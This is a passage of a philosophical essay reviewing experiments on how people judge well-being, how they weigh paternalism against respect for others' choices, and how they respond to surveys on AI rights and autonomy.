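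The choice of paperclips is another problem. Carlsmith notes that Yudkowsky picked them partly to stop his audience from sympathizing with the maximizer. Slimepriestess, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay, complained that paperclips belong with tyres and bank statements, and that a mind devoted to music would be much easier to tolerate. Even paperclips would seem different if each one were unique and stood for a moment in its maker's life. Christiano made a similar point when summarizing a view he thought Soares had misunderstood. If an AI's goal were as strange to us as ours would be to it, and came from the same sort of haphazard process that produced human desires, we might again feel that our positions could have been reversed.

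Paperclips are dull, so people may refuse to help a paperclip maker either because they see nothing good in paperclips or because they can't quite believe that anyone wants them so much. Replacing paperclips with music would bias people toward helping, since most of them already consider music good. A more informative study would ask many people who have never taken sides about AI to judge a range of ends, from admirable to pointless, with the same sincerity, effort of helping and harm to others in each case.

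## Experiments on what people count as a good life

Most of the verdicts so far come from philosophers and AI theorists. To find out what other people think about a wasted life, experimenters recruit a few hundred of them, usually online. Each participant reads a short story and rates how well the life in it goes, typically from 1 to 7. The experimenters change one fact between versions of the story, such as whether the person enjoys her work, and compare the average ratings.

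These ratings concern g_i, the good that a mind attains. They are evidence of what people think makes a life go well for the person living it, and so of what someone with concern for goods would want for her. They are much weaker evidence about deference, because a participant, like the friends who help Scanlon become an artist, could think that someone gains nothing by getting what she wants and still think that her wanting it counts.

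### Happiness, success and getting what one wants

Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024), in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, tested hedonism, desire theories and objective theories together. In their first study, 1,253 people each read one story about Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a soccer player, and answered the question "How well did Richard's life go for him?" Some stories varied only his happiness. He was a celebrated painter who felt happy all his life, or sad, or nothing much either way. Others varied only what he had wanted: to paint, nothing in particular, or to be a professional athlete. The rest varied his achievement, from worldwide fame to pictures that hardly anyone knew or liked. The average ratings were:

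| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Achievement | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |

All three factors mattered, but happiness mattered most. Making Richard miserable lowered his rating by 2.8 points, compared with 1.3 for making him a failure and about 1 for giving him a career he never wanted. In the last row, the Richard who missed out on his dream was rated no lower than the Richard who had no dream. This is awkward for desire theorists, because only the first had an unfulfilled desire.

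The achievement row supports concern for goods. In the stories, Richard doesn't care about achievement or recognition, and has a very happy life doing exactly what he wants. Yet people thought his life went better if he became famous. However, the unsuccessful Richard has to support himself by other means, and some readers may have rated his life lower for that reason.

The second study, with 1,128 people, set happiness against the other two factors. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town, goes bowling with her friends and wakes up cheerful, but still wishes she were a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is that ballerina and feels bad from morning to night, but would still choose this life over any other. On average, people rated the happy teacher 5.57 and the unhappy star 3.71. In similar stories about achievement, the happy Jenny who had achieved little got 5.02, and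 the successful but unhappy one got 3.89.

Someone who shared these ratings and cared only about Jenny's good would hope she never got her wish. But the participants rated only her life. Nobody asked them whether a friend should hide the letter inviting her to Paris, and a person could give the ballerina a 3 and still be appalled at a friend who hid it.

Bronsteen and colleagues never directly compared getting what one wants with achieving something, as a comparison of the lonely grass-counter with the reluctant mathematician behind the fence would. Their results give slight, indirect support to achievement, since achieving little counted against a happy Jenny more than missing her dream did. However, the contrasts in the stories may not have been equally strong. The ballerina who has what she wants is also very successful, and the happy teacher has friends and pupils, whom an objective list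 theorist would count in her favour.

Participants also rated how happy, successful and satisfied each character was, and the researchers calculated how well each answer predicted the well-being rating. Happiness was the strongest predictor in both sets of stories. In the stories about achievement, getting what she wanted came second, with a coefficient of 0.41, compared with 0.20 for success. In the stories about wants, success came second, with 0.18, compared with 0.09 for getting what she wanted. The study is therefore good evidence that people put happiness first, but it doesn't settle what they put second.

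Philosophers have different priorities. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 53% accepted an objective list theory of well-being, 19% desire satisfaction and 13% hedonism. Bronsteen and colleagues mention that some respondents may have read hedonism as the claim that *only* pleasure matters, which would exaggerate the gap. Still, if philosophers react to wasted lives as their theories suggest, other people may be less troubled than philosophers by a happy life with little else in it.

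### Feeling good and living badly

In 2019, Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron asked people about a man who is cheerful only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. As Bronsteen and colleagues describe the results, the man's cheerfulness influenced ratings of his happiness, his well-being and how good his life was far more than the deception did. The wording of the question also affected people's answers. The deception mattered more when they were asked whether he was "doing well" or had a "good life" than when they were asked whether he was "happy". *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* describes an earlier survey by Haybron in which people said that a similarly deluded man was happy but did not have well-being.

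Much of the later work concerns the word "happy". In *True Happiness*, Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017) described a nurse, Sarah, who feels good almost every day and is highly satisfied with her life. In one version she feels this way because she gives sick children vitamins. In the other she poisons them and likes to think about the deaths as she falls asleep. The 593 participants, including 129 classed as experts on happiness, read this story or one of two like it. Those who saw a single version rated the good characters happier than the bad ones, with averages of 6.34 and 5.44, a difference of about two thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.66). The gap was similar for people who saw both versions, and the experts answered much like the other participants.

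In another experiment, participants gave good and bad characters of this kind almost identical ratings, 6.60 and 6.57, for whether they "feel good". Phillips and colleagues concluded that people accept that a wicked person feels good but hesitate to call her happy, because the ordinary concept of happiness is partly moral.

A further experiment, with 400 people, is closer to the question of worthless ends. Some participants read about people who were poor, had terrible jobs or lived in desolate places, and others about people who were rich, comfortable or living somewhere exciting. When the stories left out how the characters felt, the average happiness ratings were 2.57 for the badly off and 5.76 for the well off. When participants read that everyone felt good and was satisfied with life, the ratings were 6.20 and 6.49. The remaining gap could have been due to chance, but it wasn't tiny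 (d = 0.32), and a larger sample might have confirmed it. The gap between good and bad people also shrank but remained clear, with averages of 6.29 and 4.93. These results suggest that people will call the grass-counter happy if he feels good, however little he has. But money and comfort are mostly useful for getting other things, and nobody in these stories lacked friendship or understanding.

One result may favour deference. Phillips and colleagues compared two men who feel good, a shallow man who lies and uses people and a white supremacist who has dedicated his life to violent terrorism. People judged the terrorist's life much worse morally but rated him happier, at 5.74 against 5.23. The researchers suggest that his life might seem more meaningful, though the experiment didn't test this explanation. If they are right, people may give some credit for wholehearted devotion to an end even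 when they loathe it.

Kneer and Haybron (2023), in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, looked again at the participants who had read both versions of a story. Of these, 67% had rated the good and the bad character equally happy, so the difference between the averages came entirely from a minority. About 80% gave equal ratings for the poisoning nurse, but only half did for an uncle who abuses his niece. Some participants explained that a man like that must be sick or deceiving himself. Kneer and Haybron think these participants didn't believe he was as well as the story described. That is hard to reconcile with the scores for "feels good", unless people think someone can feel good while something is badly wrong with them.

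They then used villains whose neighbours approve of them. In one story, Simon owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s and pays little attention to the cruelty his slaves suffer. He is cheerful, has a close family and sleeps well. The other character is a kindly doctor whose life is otherwise the same. About four in five of the 164 participants rated the good and the bad character equally happy. A similar share said that when they call someone happy, they mean only that the person has a positive state of mind.

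*The Folk Concept of the Good Life* reports a follow-up in which 283 people also judged whether each character was "doing well" and "leads a good life". Wickedness had little effect on ratings of being happy (d = 0.36) or doing well (d = 0.43), and about three quarters of participants gave the two characters equal scores on both. It had a large effect on ratings of leading a good life (d = 1.02), where the villains averaged around the midpoint of the scale. The paper concludes that "a good life" in ordinary speech means more than a life that is good for the person living it, and covers whatever matters in a life.

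So someone who says that the grass-counter did not have a good life may mean that he missed things that would have been good for him, or that his life fell short in some other way, as the plantation owner's did. Only the first meaning expresses concern for goods as defined here. A question like the one about Richard, which asks how his life went *for him*, is a better test of that concern.

### In and out of the experience machine

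Nozick was right that most people would refuse his experience machine, which offers pleasure in place of reality. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers 2013), 84% of the 79 first-year students given Nozick's version preferred reality. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven 2018) tested a shorter version, which 71% refused. When the offer was a pill instead of a machine, acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. The pill improves how people feel without replacing the world around them, so many of those who refuse the machine seem not to mind pleasure that has no basis in what is happening to them.

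People who refuse the machine may just want to keep the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the story. In The Chronicle of Higher Education's retelling, a man apologizes for a mix-up and tells you that your whole life has been a computer program, and you must decide whether you would like him to unplug you.

Weijers tried to remove the bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and must now choose one to live in. His life in the machine is much more enjoyable. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, repeated the question but made the two lives equally enjoyable. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, presented American adults online with a tidier version of Nozick's offer and told one group that their family and friends had already gone into their own machines.

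| Situation | Participants | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| You live in reality and can plug in (Nozick's version) | 79 | 16% |
| You are in the machine; your real life is in a maximum security prison | 24 | 87% |
| You are in the machine; your real life is as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | about 24 | 50% |
| You are in the machine; your real life is nothing like this one | about 24 | 59% |
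| Boris, with a much more enjoyable life in the machine | about 80 | 55% |
| Boris, with equally enjoyable lives | 81 | 10% |
| You live in reality and can plug in (tidier version) | 140 | 42% |
| The same, but family and friends have already plugged in | 101 | 68% |

De Brigard argued that people are mainly attached to the life they already have, real or not, and he defended the same view in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025). When he reversed the story, about half chose to stay in the versions without a prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that only 13% chose reality, but that figure comes from the prison version, in which anyone might prefer to stay, so citing it alone can exaggerate the effect. De Brigard also didn't give his students Nozick's original story, so comparing them with Weijers's students involves some guesswork.

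The philosopher Basil Smith suggested instead that people who stay where they are may be sensibly holding on to friends and places they love. Weijers's online experiment supports this, since acceptance rose by 26 points when refusing the machine no longer let people keep their family and friends. Reality seems to matter to people largely because other people are in it, although a third still refused the machine when everyone close to them had gone.

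Rowland's result is the clearest evidence that people want more than pleasure for others. When the lives were equally pleasant, 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose reality for his own sake. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland gave them no way to say that the lives were equally good. But Rowland asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 thought that the choice made no difference. A better objection is that choosing reality required giving up no pleasure, so even somebody who was nearly certain that only pleasure matters would choose it, just in case. Rowland's participants may therefore give reality very little weight. When reality meant giving up a lot of pleasure, Weijers's students were almost evenly split.

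All these experiments share a weakness as tests of whether people defer to someone's desires or are concerned with his goods. Participants presumably assume that Boris wants his life to be real, so a desire theorist and an objective list theorist would both send him back to reality. To separate the two theories, experimenters would need to have Boris say that he has thought it over and doesn't care in the least whether his friends exist. Participants who still chose reality for him would be judging by goods.

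People also answer differently for themselves and for others. In Weijers's student experiments, acceptance of the experience machine rose by about 12 points when the choice was for a stranger. In *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, Löhr mentions earlier findings that some laypeople who refuse the machine for themselves would still advise a stranger to enter it permanently. Weijers considered choices for a stranger less biased because the respondents' own lives aren't at stake. Another explanation is that many people value living in reality for its own sake in their own lives, but don't assume that a stranger must too. If so, they judge a stranger's good mainly by how the stranger would feel, which would fit the high weight on happiness that Bronsteen and colleagues found.

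Many participants also ignore the rules of the story. About a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's experiment gave reasons that the story had excluded, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Philosophers did no better in Löhr's study, which found mistakes of this kind among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. Kneer and Haybron found the same problem with the abusive uncle.

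### Other languages and other minds

Most of these participants speak English, and many are American internet users or university students. Smith objected that the students in the machine experiments do not represent English speakers, let alone humanity. The encyclopedia replies that this misses the point, because the experimenters only wanted to test an argument philosophers had based on their own intuitions. That is a fair defence of the experimenters, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what humans in general value.

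Smith's own sample was broader and included people of various backgrounds in two countries. When he asked them about leaving the machine and starting a new life, 71% said they would stay, compared with 59% of De Brigard's students on a similar question. Weijers thinks most of this difference comes from Smith's extra emphasis on starting again, so students may not answer very differently from other people. Language is a harder problem. *The Folk Concept of the Good Life* warns that its results may hold only for speakers of American English, and cites the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who argues that many languages may have no equivalent of the phrase "good life".

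The characters in these stories are also all human, so readers use what they know about humans to fill in what a story leaves out. They suspect that a child abuser is secretly in torment, or that a man who counts grass is lonely. Such guesses may be right about a person, but they are no guide to a mind that has wanted only paperclips from the start. People's emphasis on happiness is hard to apply to such a mind too. Someone who judges lives mostly by how they feel may think that an unfeeling machine's life cannot go well, or may judge it instead by its success or the worth of what it makes.

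One of Richard's lives comes a little closer to this case. In the neutral version of the happiness story, he has always wanted to paint, becomes one of the most celebrated artists of his time, and "goes through life without feeling strongly either way." Participants rated his life 5.77 out of 7, so they don't seem to think that a life needs strong feelings to go well. But he is a man with a talent most people admire, and participants may have assumed he had the quiet pleasures and friendships they would expect of any painter. They would first have to decide whether a machine that made its paperclips and felt nothing had a life to rate.

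## Experiments and everyday practice in helping people who want something else

Rating a stranger's life from 1 to 7 has no effect on the stranger, and someone who gives the miserable ballerina a 3 might still drive her to the audition. To find out whether people serve others' ends or others' good, we have to see what they do when they can help or interfere, preferably with real money. Economists and psychologists have run many such experiments, and in most of them a good share of people refuse to give others what they want. Refusing can look like concern for the other person's good, but it may also be deference to their ends, if granting the request would defeat the purpose behind it.

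### Dried-up markers

In *When kids know better*, Alia Martin and Kristina Olson had an experimenter ask three-year-olds for objects that did not suit her task. According to Nicholson, in *Three-Year-Olds Know Better*, 58 children examined pairs such as a working marker and a dried-up one, or a real phone and a toy. If the experimenter asked for the dud to use in the ordinary way, the children usually handed her the one that worked instead. But BPS Research Digest (2013) adds that when she had an unusual task for which the dud would do, they happily passed it to her. So the children had worked out what she was trying to do, and weren't just reluctant to give people broken things.

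A child who refuses to hand over a dried-up marker and gives the experimenter a working one corrects her choice of means, which makes her more likely to achieve her end. If the child had decided that writing was a waste of the experimenter's time and given her an apple, the child would have overridden her end. A rough test is to tell the person the relevant facts and see whether she changes her request. The experimenter will want the working marker once she knows hers is dry, but Rawls's grass-counter will still want directions to the park after being offered a ticket to a mathematics conference.

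The test is less clear when a request serves one of a person's ends at the expense of another. In *What You Want Versus What's Good for You*, Martin, Lin and Olson presented 100 five-year-olds with a request for chocolate that would make the requester sick. The children overrode the request if they could give fruit snacks instead, but not if the alternative was carrots. Presumably the person wanted a treat and also wanted not to be sick, and fruit snacks serve both ends. A child who cared only about the person's health should have given carrots just as readily, and a child who only followed instructions would have given the chocolate. The children may have been deferring to everything the person wanted or, more simply, giving what they would have liked to get.

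### Letting people make mistakes

Adults correct mistaken means too, but they care a lot about how they do it. In *Free to Fail* (2023), Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues asked 8,004 Americans to make a decision about a stranger's bonus. The stranger could take $4 for certain or gamble on an even chance of $10 or nothing. He preferred the gamble only because he had the odds wrong, and the participants knew this. Some could tell him the true odds and let him choose. Others could only take away the choice and give him the $4, or let him gamble by mistake.

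About 87% of the first group gave him the information, but only about a third of the second group took away his choice. It made little difference whether he had miscalculated the odds himself or received bad information, and Republicans behaved much like everyone else.

Both interventions give the stranger the same $4, which is what he would want. If participants had cared only about whether he got it, they would have intervened equally often in both groups. Many of them must also have cared about who made the choice. Leaving the stranger alone for that reason is a kind of forbearance, but it protects something different from the forbearance defined earlier. These participants let him end up with a gamble he wouldn't want, so they respected his choice at the expense of his end.

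In a second experiment, with 6,033 people, Bartling and colleagues found almost the same split, with 82.5% giving the information and 35.4% imposing the $4. A third group had to give the stranger either the $4 or the gamble, with no way of letting him choose, and 69.8% gave the $4. They estimate from the gap between the last two percentages that 34.4% of Americans would help the stranger get what he would want on reflection, but only by means that leave him free to choose. Each participant made only one decision, so this estimate comes from comparing groups and depends on assumptions about how consistent people are.

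The 30.2% who gave him the gamble are harder to understand, because they knew he would prefer the $4 if he had the facts. The gamble pays $5 on average, so some may have thought it the better deal regardless of what he preferred. Participants who liked taking risks were less likely to give him the $4, which suggests that some chose according to their own tastes.

### Imposing patience

There was little to disapprove of in the stranger's ends in that experiment. *What Motivates Paternalism* (Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels, 2020) examined an end that many people look down on, having money now instead of more money later. Its 303 participants in Cologne each put together menus for someone who would come to the laboratory later. A typical menu had three options: nothing today and €15 in six months, €3 today and €10 in six months, or €5 today and €1 in six months. Participants could delete options,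 as long as they left at least one. They could also write the other person a message or mark an option as a bad idea, so they didn't have to delete anything just to express an opinion.

They deleted the least patient option 32.7% of the time and the most patient one 5.1% of the time. The more money an option gave up, the more often they deleted it. One participant explained, "I wanted to protect him from himself." Another 38.3% of participants never deleted anything, though they advised against impatience as much as the others did. In 65% of the rounds with a deletion, participants said that the shorter menu was better for the other person, but in 26% they said it was worse. Few of them can have been acting out of spite, since only nine people in the whole experiment docked a stranger's pay when they had the chance. Some may have been confused.

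It is not obvious whether deleting an impatient option corrects how people pursue their ends or overrides the ends themselves. People who take €5 today may regret it in six months, in which case deleting the option helps them get what they want overall. But they may have rent to pay, or may care less about the future. Three further results help separate these cases.

Participants deleted slightly more options when the earliest payment was a week away than when it was immediate. If they had been protecting people from the lure of immediate cash, which economists often blame for impatience, they should have deleted fewer. In another condition, participants learned how the other person described himself. They allowed more impatience to someone who said he was impatient and happy about it than to someone who said he was impatient and often regretted his decisions. So they took some account of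 what he wanted for himself, but they still blocked choices they found too impatient, even for people content with their impatience. Ambuehl and colleagues also suggest that participants disliked enforcing impatience, even on patient people who regretted being so careful.

The third result comes from a version in which both payments arrived on the same day, one in euros and the other in tokens. Only the recipient knew what his tokens were worth, so participants had no grounds for thinking he valued them wrongly. They deleted options and called it helpful in 11.7% of these rounds, compared with 26.0% of the ordinary ones. Because this well-meant interference fell by more than half when there was no preference to disapprove of, at least some of the deletions in the main experiment look like attempts to override the recipient's ends.

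Participants largely imposed their own standards on others. Among those who deleted anything, the most patient allowed others about €1 less in early payment than the least patient. People also assumed that others would choose much as they would. As a result, 29.5% of the most patient quarter underestimated how many people their restrictions would affect, compared with 9.0% of the least patient quarter. Someone who sincerely wants what is good for another person may therefore promote her own idea of a good life without realizing how much the other person disagrees.

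This tendency is stronger towards people who seem different. In *Far from free*, Brütt and Ernst (2025) repeated the task with 600 Americans, who first picked the four traits most central to their identity, such as religion or politics. Each then made decisions for one person from the most similar tenth of the recipients and one from the least similar tenth. On average, participants thought they shared 3.3 of the four traits with the first person and 1.0 with the second. They restricted both about equally often, but relied more on what they thought the recipient would choose when deciding for the similar person, and more on what they would choose themselves when deciding for the dissimilar one. They were also less likely to say that a restriction benefited the dissimilar person.

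An alien would share none of the four traits, so people might impose their own preferences on it even more. I would not rely on this heavily, because everyone in the experiment wanted money and disagreed only about when to get it. People who know that they don't understand a creature may become more cautious. *Knowledge and Freedom* (2024) examined how people govern others who have less information than they do. Brütt and Ernst summarize research on this question as showing that people interfere less when more information is available. So in experiments where the recipient knows little, part of the interference must come from fear that the recipient will make a mistake, which is a worry about means.

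### Gifts with strings attached

Cash lets the recipient pursue almost anything, so giving it is the closest thing in ordinary life to unconditional assistance. Most donors don't seem to like giving it much. In one experiment, people could help a smoker with diabetes who was willing to pay something for nicotine patches, but less than the shops charged, so cash would have been worth more to the smoker than patches of the same price. Yet people who could give only patches gave 40% more on average than people who could give only money. When donors could give both, more than 90% of the donations were patches. The results held when the experimenters used exercise instead of patches, or food stamps instead of money.

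These donors seem to have put the smoker's health ahead of what the smoker would have bought, which is concern for the smoker's good. They might reply that addicts underrate how glad they would be to quit, in which case the patches correct the smoker's choice of means. Or the donors may not have cared much about the smoker's health and simply disliked the thought of paying for cigarettes.

Gangadharan, Grossman and colleagues (2018) also report, in *Paternalistic giving*, that all types of donors prefer to give in kind, though how strongly depends on why they give. In *Paternalism and Ethnicity in Giving* (Jones, 2017), an Australian experiment, almost 60% of donors restricted how the recipient could use their gift even when the restriction was costly. More donors chose an Indigenous recipient when they could attach restrictions, which suggests that a stereotype about how the recipient would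 spend the money influenced their choice.

Schroeder, Waytz and Epley (2017), in *Endorsing Help For Others That You Oppose For Yourself*, tested such beliefs by telling 202 Americans about an African people they called the Nians. Half the participants read, among other things, that 14% of Nians were illiterate, and the other half that 86% were literate. Each participant then divided 25 cents between themselves, the Red Cross and GiveDirectly, a charity that transfers cash to poor people in Kenya and Uganda. People who had read the flattering version gave GiveDirectly about 2 cents more than the Red Cross, while those who had read the unflattering version gave it about 1 cent less. The Nians' apparent need for the money affected how much people gave in total but had no clear effect on which charity they preferred.

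The researchers then asked 518 visitors to a Chicago museum to vote on which of two charities should receive $1,000. The charity that gave cash received 46.3% of the votes when a recording described the recipients as smart and ambitious, and 37.5% when it described them as illiterate and resigned. But the ambitious recipients also hoped to start businesses, while the others needed food and medicine, so voters may partly have been matching the gift to the need.

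If donors choose food because they think the recipients would carry out their own plans badly, they are correcting means, and they might defer completely to people they thought competent. But it is hard to establish that this is their reason, because Schroeder and colleagues measured unwise spending partly by asking whether recipients would buy jewelry or alcohol. A man who buys a necklace for his wife may have planned the purchase for months. A donor who calls it a waste disapproves of what he wants rather than doubting his competence.

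People also apply a different standard to themselves. When 98 Americans compared five pairs of policies on matters such as diet and debt, they judged the restrictive policy more effective for an average citizen in 2.58 pairs on average, but for themselves in only 1.58. They also rated their own self-control well above the average citizen's. In another of the experiments, participants thought restrictive policies against obesity would work better on them if asked the day after Thanksgiving rather than the day before.

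### Why voters prefer food to cash

Governments give a lot of aid in kind. According to lecture slides from MIT, most American transfer spending goes to things like health insurance, school lunches and housing, and cash aid for people below retirement age almost disappeared after the 1996 welfare reform. Some reasons for giving in kind are practical and have nothing to do with anyone's ends or good. Rich people might pretend to be poor to get cash but would hardly do so for a place in public housing. Giving goods can also affect local prices, and farmers and builders lobby for in-kind aid. Even so, Currie and Gahvari reviewed the evidence in *Transfers in Cash and in Kind* and concluded that two of the leading explanations are paternalism and taxpayers' preferences about what recipients consume.

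These two explanations are easy to confuse. A taxpayer may want aid to a poor family spent on food for the family's sake, or because she thinks that is what taxes are for. Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues (2025), in *Interventionist Preferences and the Welfare State*, tried to separate the motives in an experiment with members of the American public and recipients of food stamps. Under the plan registered as *Paternalism in the Welfare State* (Ambuehl, 2023), participants could restrict a real transfer that the researchers would deliver to a welfare recipient. Many wanted to do so. The researchers then estimated how much of this came from concern for the recipient's welfare, how much from liking or disliking control over someone else, and how much from fixed views about the proper form of aid.

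The last two motives explained most of what people did. Ambuehl and colleagues also found that people misjudged what recipients wanted, so their restrictions were tighter than they intended. People on the political right restricted more, particularly when the recipient was black. Voters' preference for food stamps is therefore poor evidence of concern for recipients' good, and it is not evidence of deference to their wishes either. A voter who thinks aid should be food, regardless of what the recipient wants or what would do her good, has an attitude about aid and not really about the recipient.

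Some in-kind aid would make sense even to someone who deferred to recipients about their ends. Chorniy, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, in *Paternalistic Social Assistance*, model a government that helps people who have trouble with self-control, and find that it should always give some of the aid as food. If recipients themselves would want to resist the temptation, this helps them achieve their own ends. However, restricting aid can also prevent good purchases. The same researchers found that people filled more prescriptions for new illnesses after they began to receive a cash benefit, but not after they began to receive food stamps.

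A minority of donors prefer to give cash, and a few prefer it even when other aid would do much more good. The essay *Where should anti-paternalists donate?* cites estimates that mosquito nets do about four times as much good per dollar as GiveDirectly's cash, and deworming drugs about ten times as much. It considers people who would still give cash because it lets the poor decide for themselves. For these donors, error and expense are arguments for the nets, so practical reasons can't explain their choice. But it isn't clear that they are deferring to the recipients' ends. Parents want their children to survive malaria, and if the estimates are right, a net may serve that end better than the money would. Like the people who let the stranger gamble, such donors seem to value the choice itself. They also don't have to decide whether to pay for something pointless, because most can assume that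 their money will go on food or a roof. We don't know how many would keep giving if it went on monuments, like the one in Scanlon's example.

### Patients who refuse treatment

In many countries, a competent adult may refuse any medical treatment, even if she will die without it and her doctors think her reasons are foolish. This rule looks like very pure forbearance. The usual example is a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion. Doctors may argue with her, but they may not transfuse her against her will, even while she is asleep.

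The rule does not extend to assistance. A patient may turn down an operation, but she cannot make a surgeon perform one that he thinks will do her no good. A competent patient may refuse treatment and be left to die whatever her reasons, but most places that permit assisted dying require her to have a good enough reason for wanting it, usually a terminal illness or unbearable suffering.

Even when doctors accept a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood, they may not be deferring to her ends. Her end is to obey God, and she believes that God forbids her to accept blood. If she is wrong about what God forbids, she has only mistaken the means, but the rule that doctors must accept her refusal still prevents them from giving her a transfusion. The rule protects competent people's decisions, including those that defeat their own purposes. It gives much less protection to parents' decisions for young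 children, and courts will often order a transfusion that the parents have refused.

There are also practical reasons for the rule. Doctors make mistakes, and they are poor judges of how much a patient would mind living with a disability. Some have abused their power, for example by sterilizing women without their consent. And if hospitals treated people by force, frightened patients would stay away. Someone who cared only about patients' health might support the rule for these reasons alone. To find out whether anything else supports it, we could ask people about a case in which the doctor is certain of the prognosis, has no bad motive, and could keep the transfusion secret from everyone. I suspect most would still object. But some of them would be objecting to the physical intrusion on an unwilling patient, and might still support taxing the same patient's cigarettes to protect their health.

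### Peoples who want no contact

A few governments leave whole societies alone. India forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, whose inhabitants have met visitors with arrows. Brazil's policy since 1987 has been not to seek contact with isolated groups in the Amazon unless their survival is in danger. Officials don't ask whether these groups would be better off with dentists and schools, although many people would say they would.

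Practical reasons alone could explain the policy here. Isolated peoples have little immunity to diseases such as measles and influenza, and contact has sometimes killed half a group within a few years. Loggers and miners tend to follow officials who make contact. Landing on North Sentinel is also dangerous. Someone who only wanted the islanders to live long and healthy lives, and had no respect for their ends, would probably keep the boats away too.

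Suppose that vaccines and strict policing made contact safe. Some anthropologists already argue for carefully planned contact, partly because very small groups may die out and partly because they think many isolated people would welcome trade if they weren't afraid of being killed. Their opponents answer that people who shoot at boats have made it clear they don't want contact. Both sides appeal to what the isolated people want, but the opponents rely on the wishes those people express, while the anthropologists rely on the wishes they would have if they knew more. The disagreement is like the one between a person who lets the stranger gamble and one who gives him the $4.

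For about a quarter of a century, Brazilian officials went beyond forbearance by protecting some 8,000 hectares of forest for one man, the last survivor of his people, who avoided everyone until his death in 2022. Outsiders called him the Man of the Hole because he dug deep holes inside his huts, for reasons nobody ever learned. Officials sometimes left him tools and seeds. He lived without friendship or conversation, and protecting the forest for him kept it from neighbouring ranchers who would have liked the land. Fear of infecting him explains why officials kept their distance, but not why they went to so much trouble to let him live as he chose. They may have been trying to make up for the killing of his people, or following a rule written for whole communities. Even so, their conduct is as clear an example as any of helping someone live in a way that most of us would find empty.

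### Where the results disagree

Sorting the experiments by whether the helper corrects a means or overrides an end gives a less tidy picture than one might expect.

| What the person wants | What helpers can do instead | How often they do it | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dried-up marker, to write with | Hand over a working one | Usually | Means |
| A gamble, because of wrong odds | Explain the odds | 83–88% | Means |
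| A gamble, because of wrong odds | Impose the $4 | 30–35% | Means |
| Money soon, at a high cost | Delete the option | 33% | Partly means, partly ends |
| Cash more than patches | Give patches | Over 90% of donations | Mostly ends |

The figure for imposing the $4 is much lower than the figure for patches, the opposite of what we would expect if people freely corrected means but respected ends. The method of helping seems to matter more than whether the help corrects means or ends. Only about a third of people take an option away, even to give someone what he would want, while far more will choose what goes into a gift. Perhaps donors feel that the money is still theirs, whereas the stranger's choice already belongs to him. This is close to Mill's view of what friends may do. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different countries, stakes and recipients.

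The researchers also reached different conclusions about motives. Participants in Cologne mostly believed that their restrictions helped, while Americans restricting aid to welfare recipients acted mainly for other reasons. This may be because people had no reason to resent a fellow participant in a laboratory, but already had opinions about welfare. The methods also differed. The Cologne researchers asked whether a restriction was better for the other person, and people may say it was even if they imposed it for another reason.

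The experimenters agree most that other people's wishes count for something. Participants in Cologne were more permissive toward people who were happy with their impatience, and five-year-olds would not replace chocolate with carrots. But nearly everyone in these experiments wanted something ordinary, such as money or sweets, and helpers could usually suspect a mistake or weakness of will. None of the experimenters asked donors to help someone who wanted money to count blades of grass and had reached that decision after understanding all the facts and thinking it over.

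## Surveys and public statements on AI interests and human replacement

The helpers in those experiments were helping other people. Surveys about artificial intelligence at least ask about a mind that isn't human, although respondents can give generous answers without spending any money or effort. The most useful surveys ask separately about protecting an AI from harm and about letting it run its own affairs.

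### Protection and self-direction

In *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights*, Lima, Kim and colleagues (2020) asked 1,270 American internet users about eleven rights that future robots and AI programs might have. The scale ran from −2 for strong disagreement to +2 for strong agreement. Only protection from cruel treatment had a positive average, at 0.17. Free choice of occupation averaged −0.74 and the right to life −0.96.

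If respondents had simply put a robot's welfare ahead of its freedom, they should have objected more to killing it than to choosing its job for it. Perhaps they doubted that the robots could feel, since the survey never said they could. They might still object to cruelty because people who mistreat robots may go on to mistreat other people, which is why Kate Darling, a scholar of robot ethics, had proposed protecting robots from it.

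The answers also depended on the wording. People were less willing to protect robots from cruelty when the statement called this a "right". They were more willing to let AI programs choose their work when the statement said that no one can coerce them. One group read a few cards about companies and a New Zealand river that have legal rights, and the group's average support for robot rights then rose by 0.41 points. Reading the cards took about a minute and a half, so these opinions can't have been very firm.

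Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, dealt with the doubt about feeling by asking people to suppose they were confident that an AI had subjective experience, which includes feeling pleasure and pain. They surveyed 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024. About 340 members of the public and 230 researchers rated each of these proposals:

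| What the AI should have | Public: agree | Public: disagree | Researchers: agree | Researchers: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care and protection, as people treat their pets | 55% | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| Legal protection from harm and mistreatment | 48% | 28% | 57% | 19% |
| "Computing rights", such as energy and updates | 49% | 29% | 35% | 40% |
| The same respect and treatment as other people | 49% | 33% | 43% | 37% |
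| Some civil and political rights | 36% | 48% | 29% | 49% |
| Autonomy to act freely, outside others' control | 33% | 51% | 29% | 57% |

Support for legal protection exceeded support for autonomy by 16 points among the public and 28 points among the researchers. The public's most popular option was to treat the AI like a pet. Good owners care deeply about a dog's welfare, but they decide where it lives and whether it breeds. Many people also favoured computing rights. These resemble the general-purpose means that Rawls wanted to distribute, because an AI could use energy for almost anything. Some of the public would apparently give an AI resources but not freedom.

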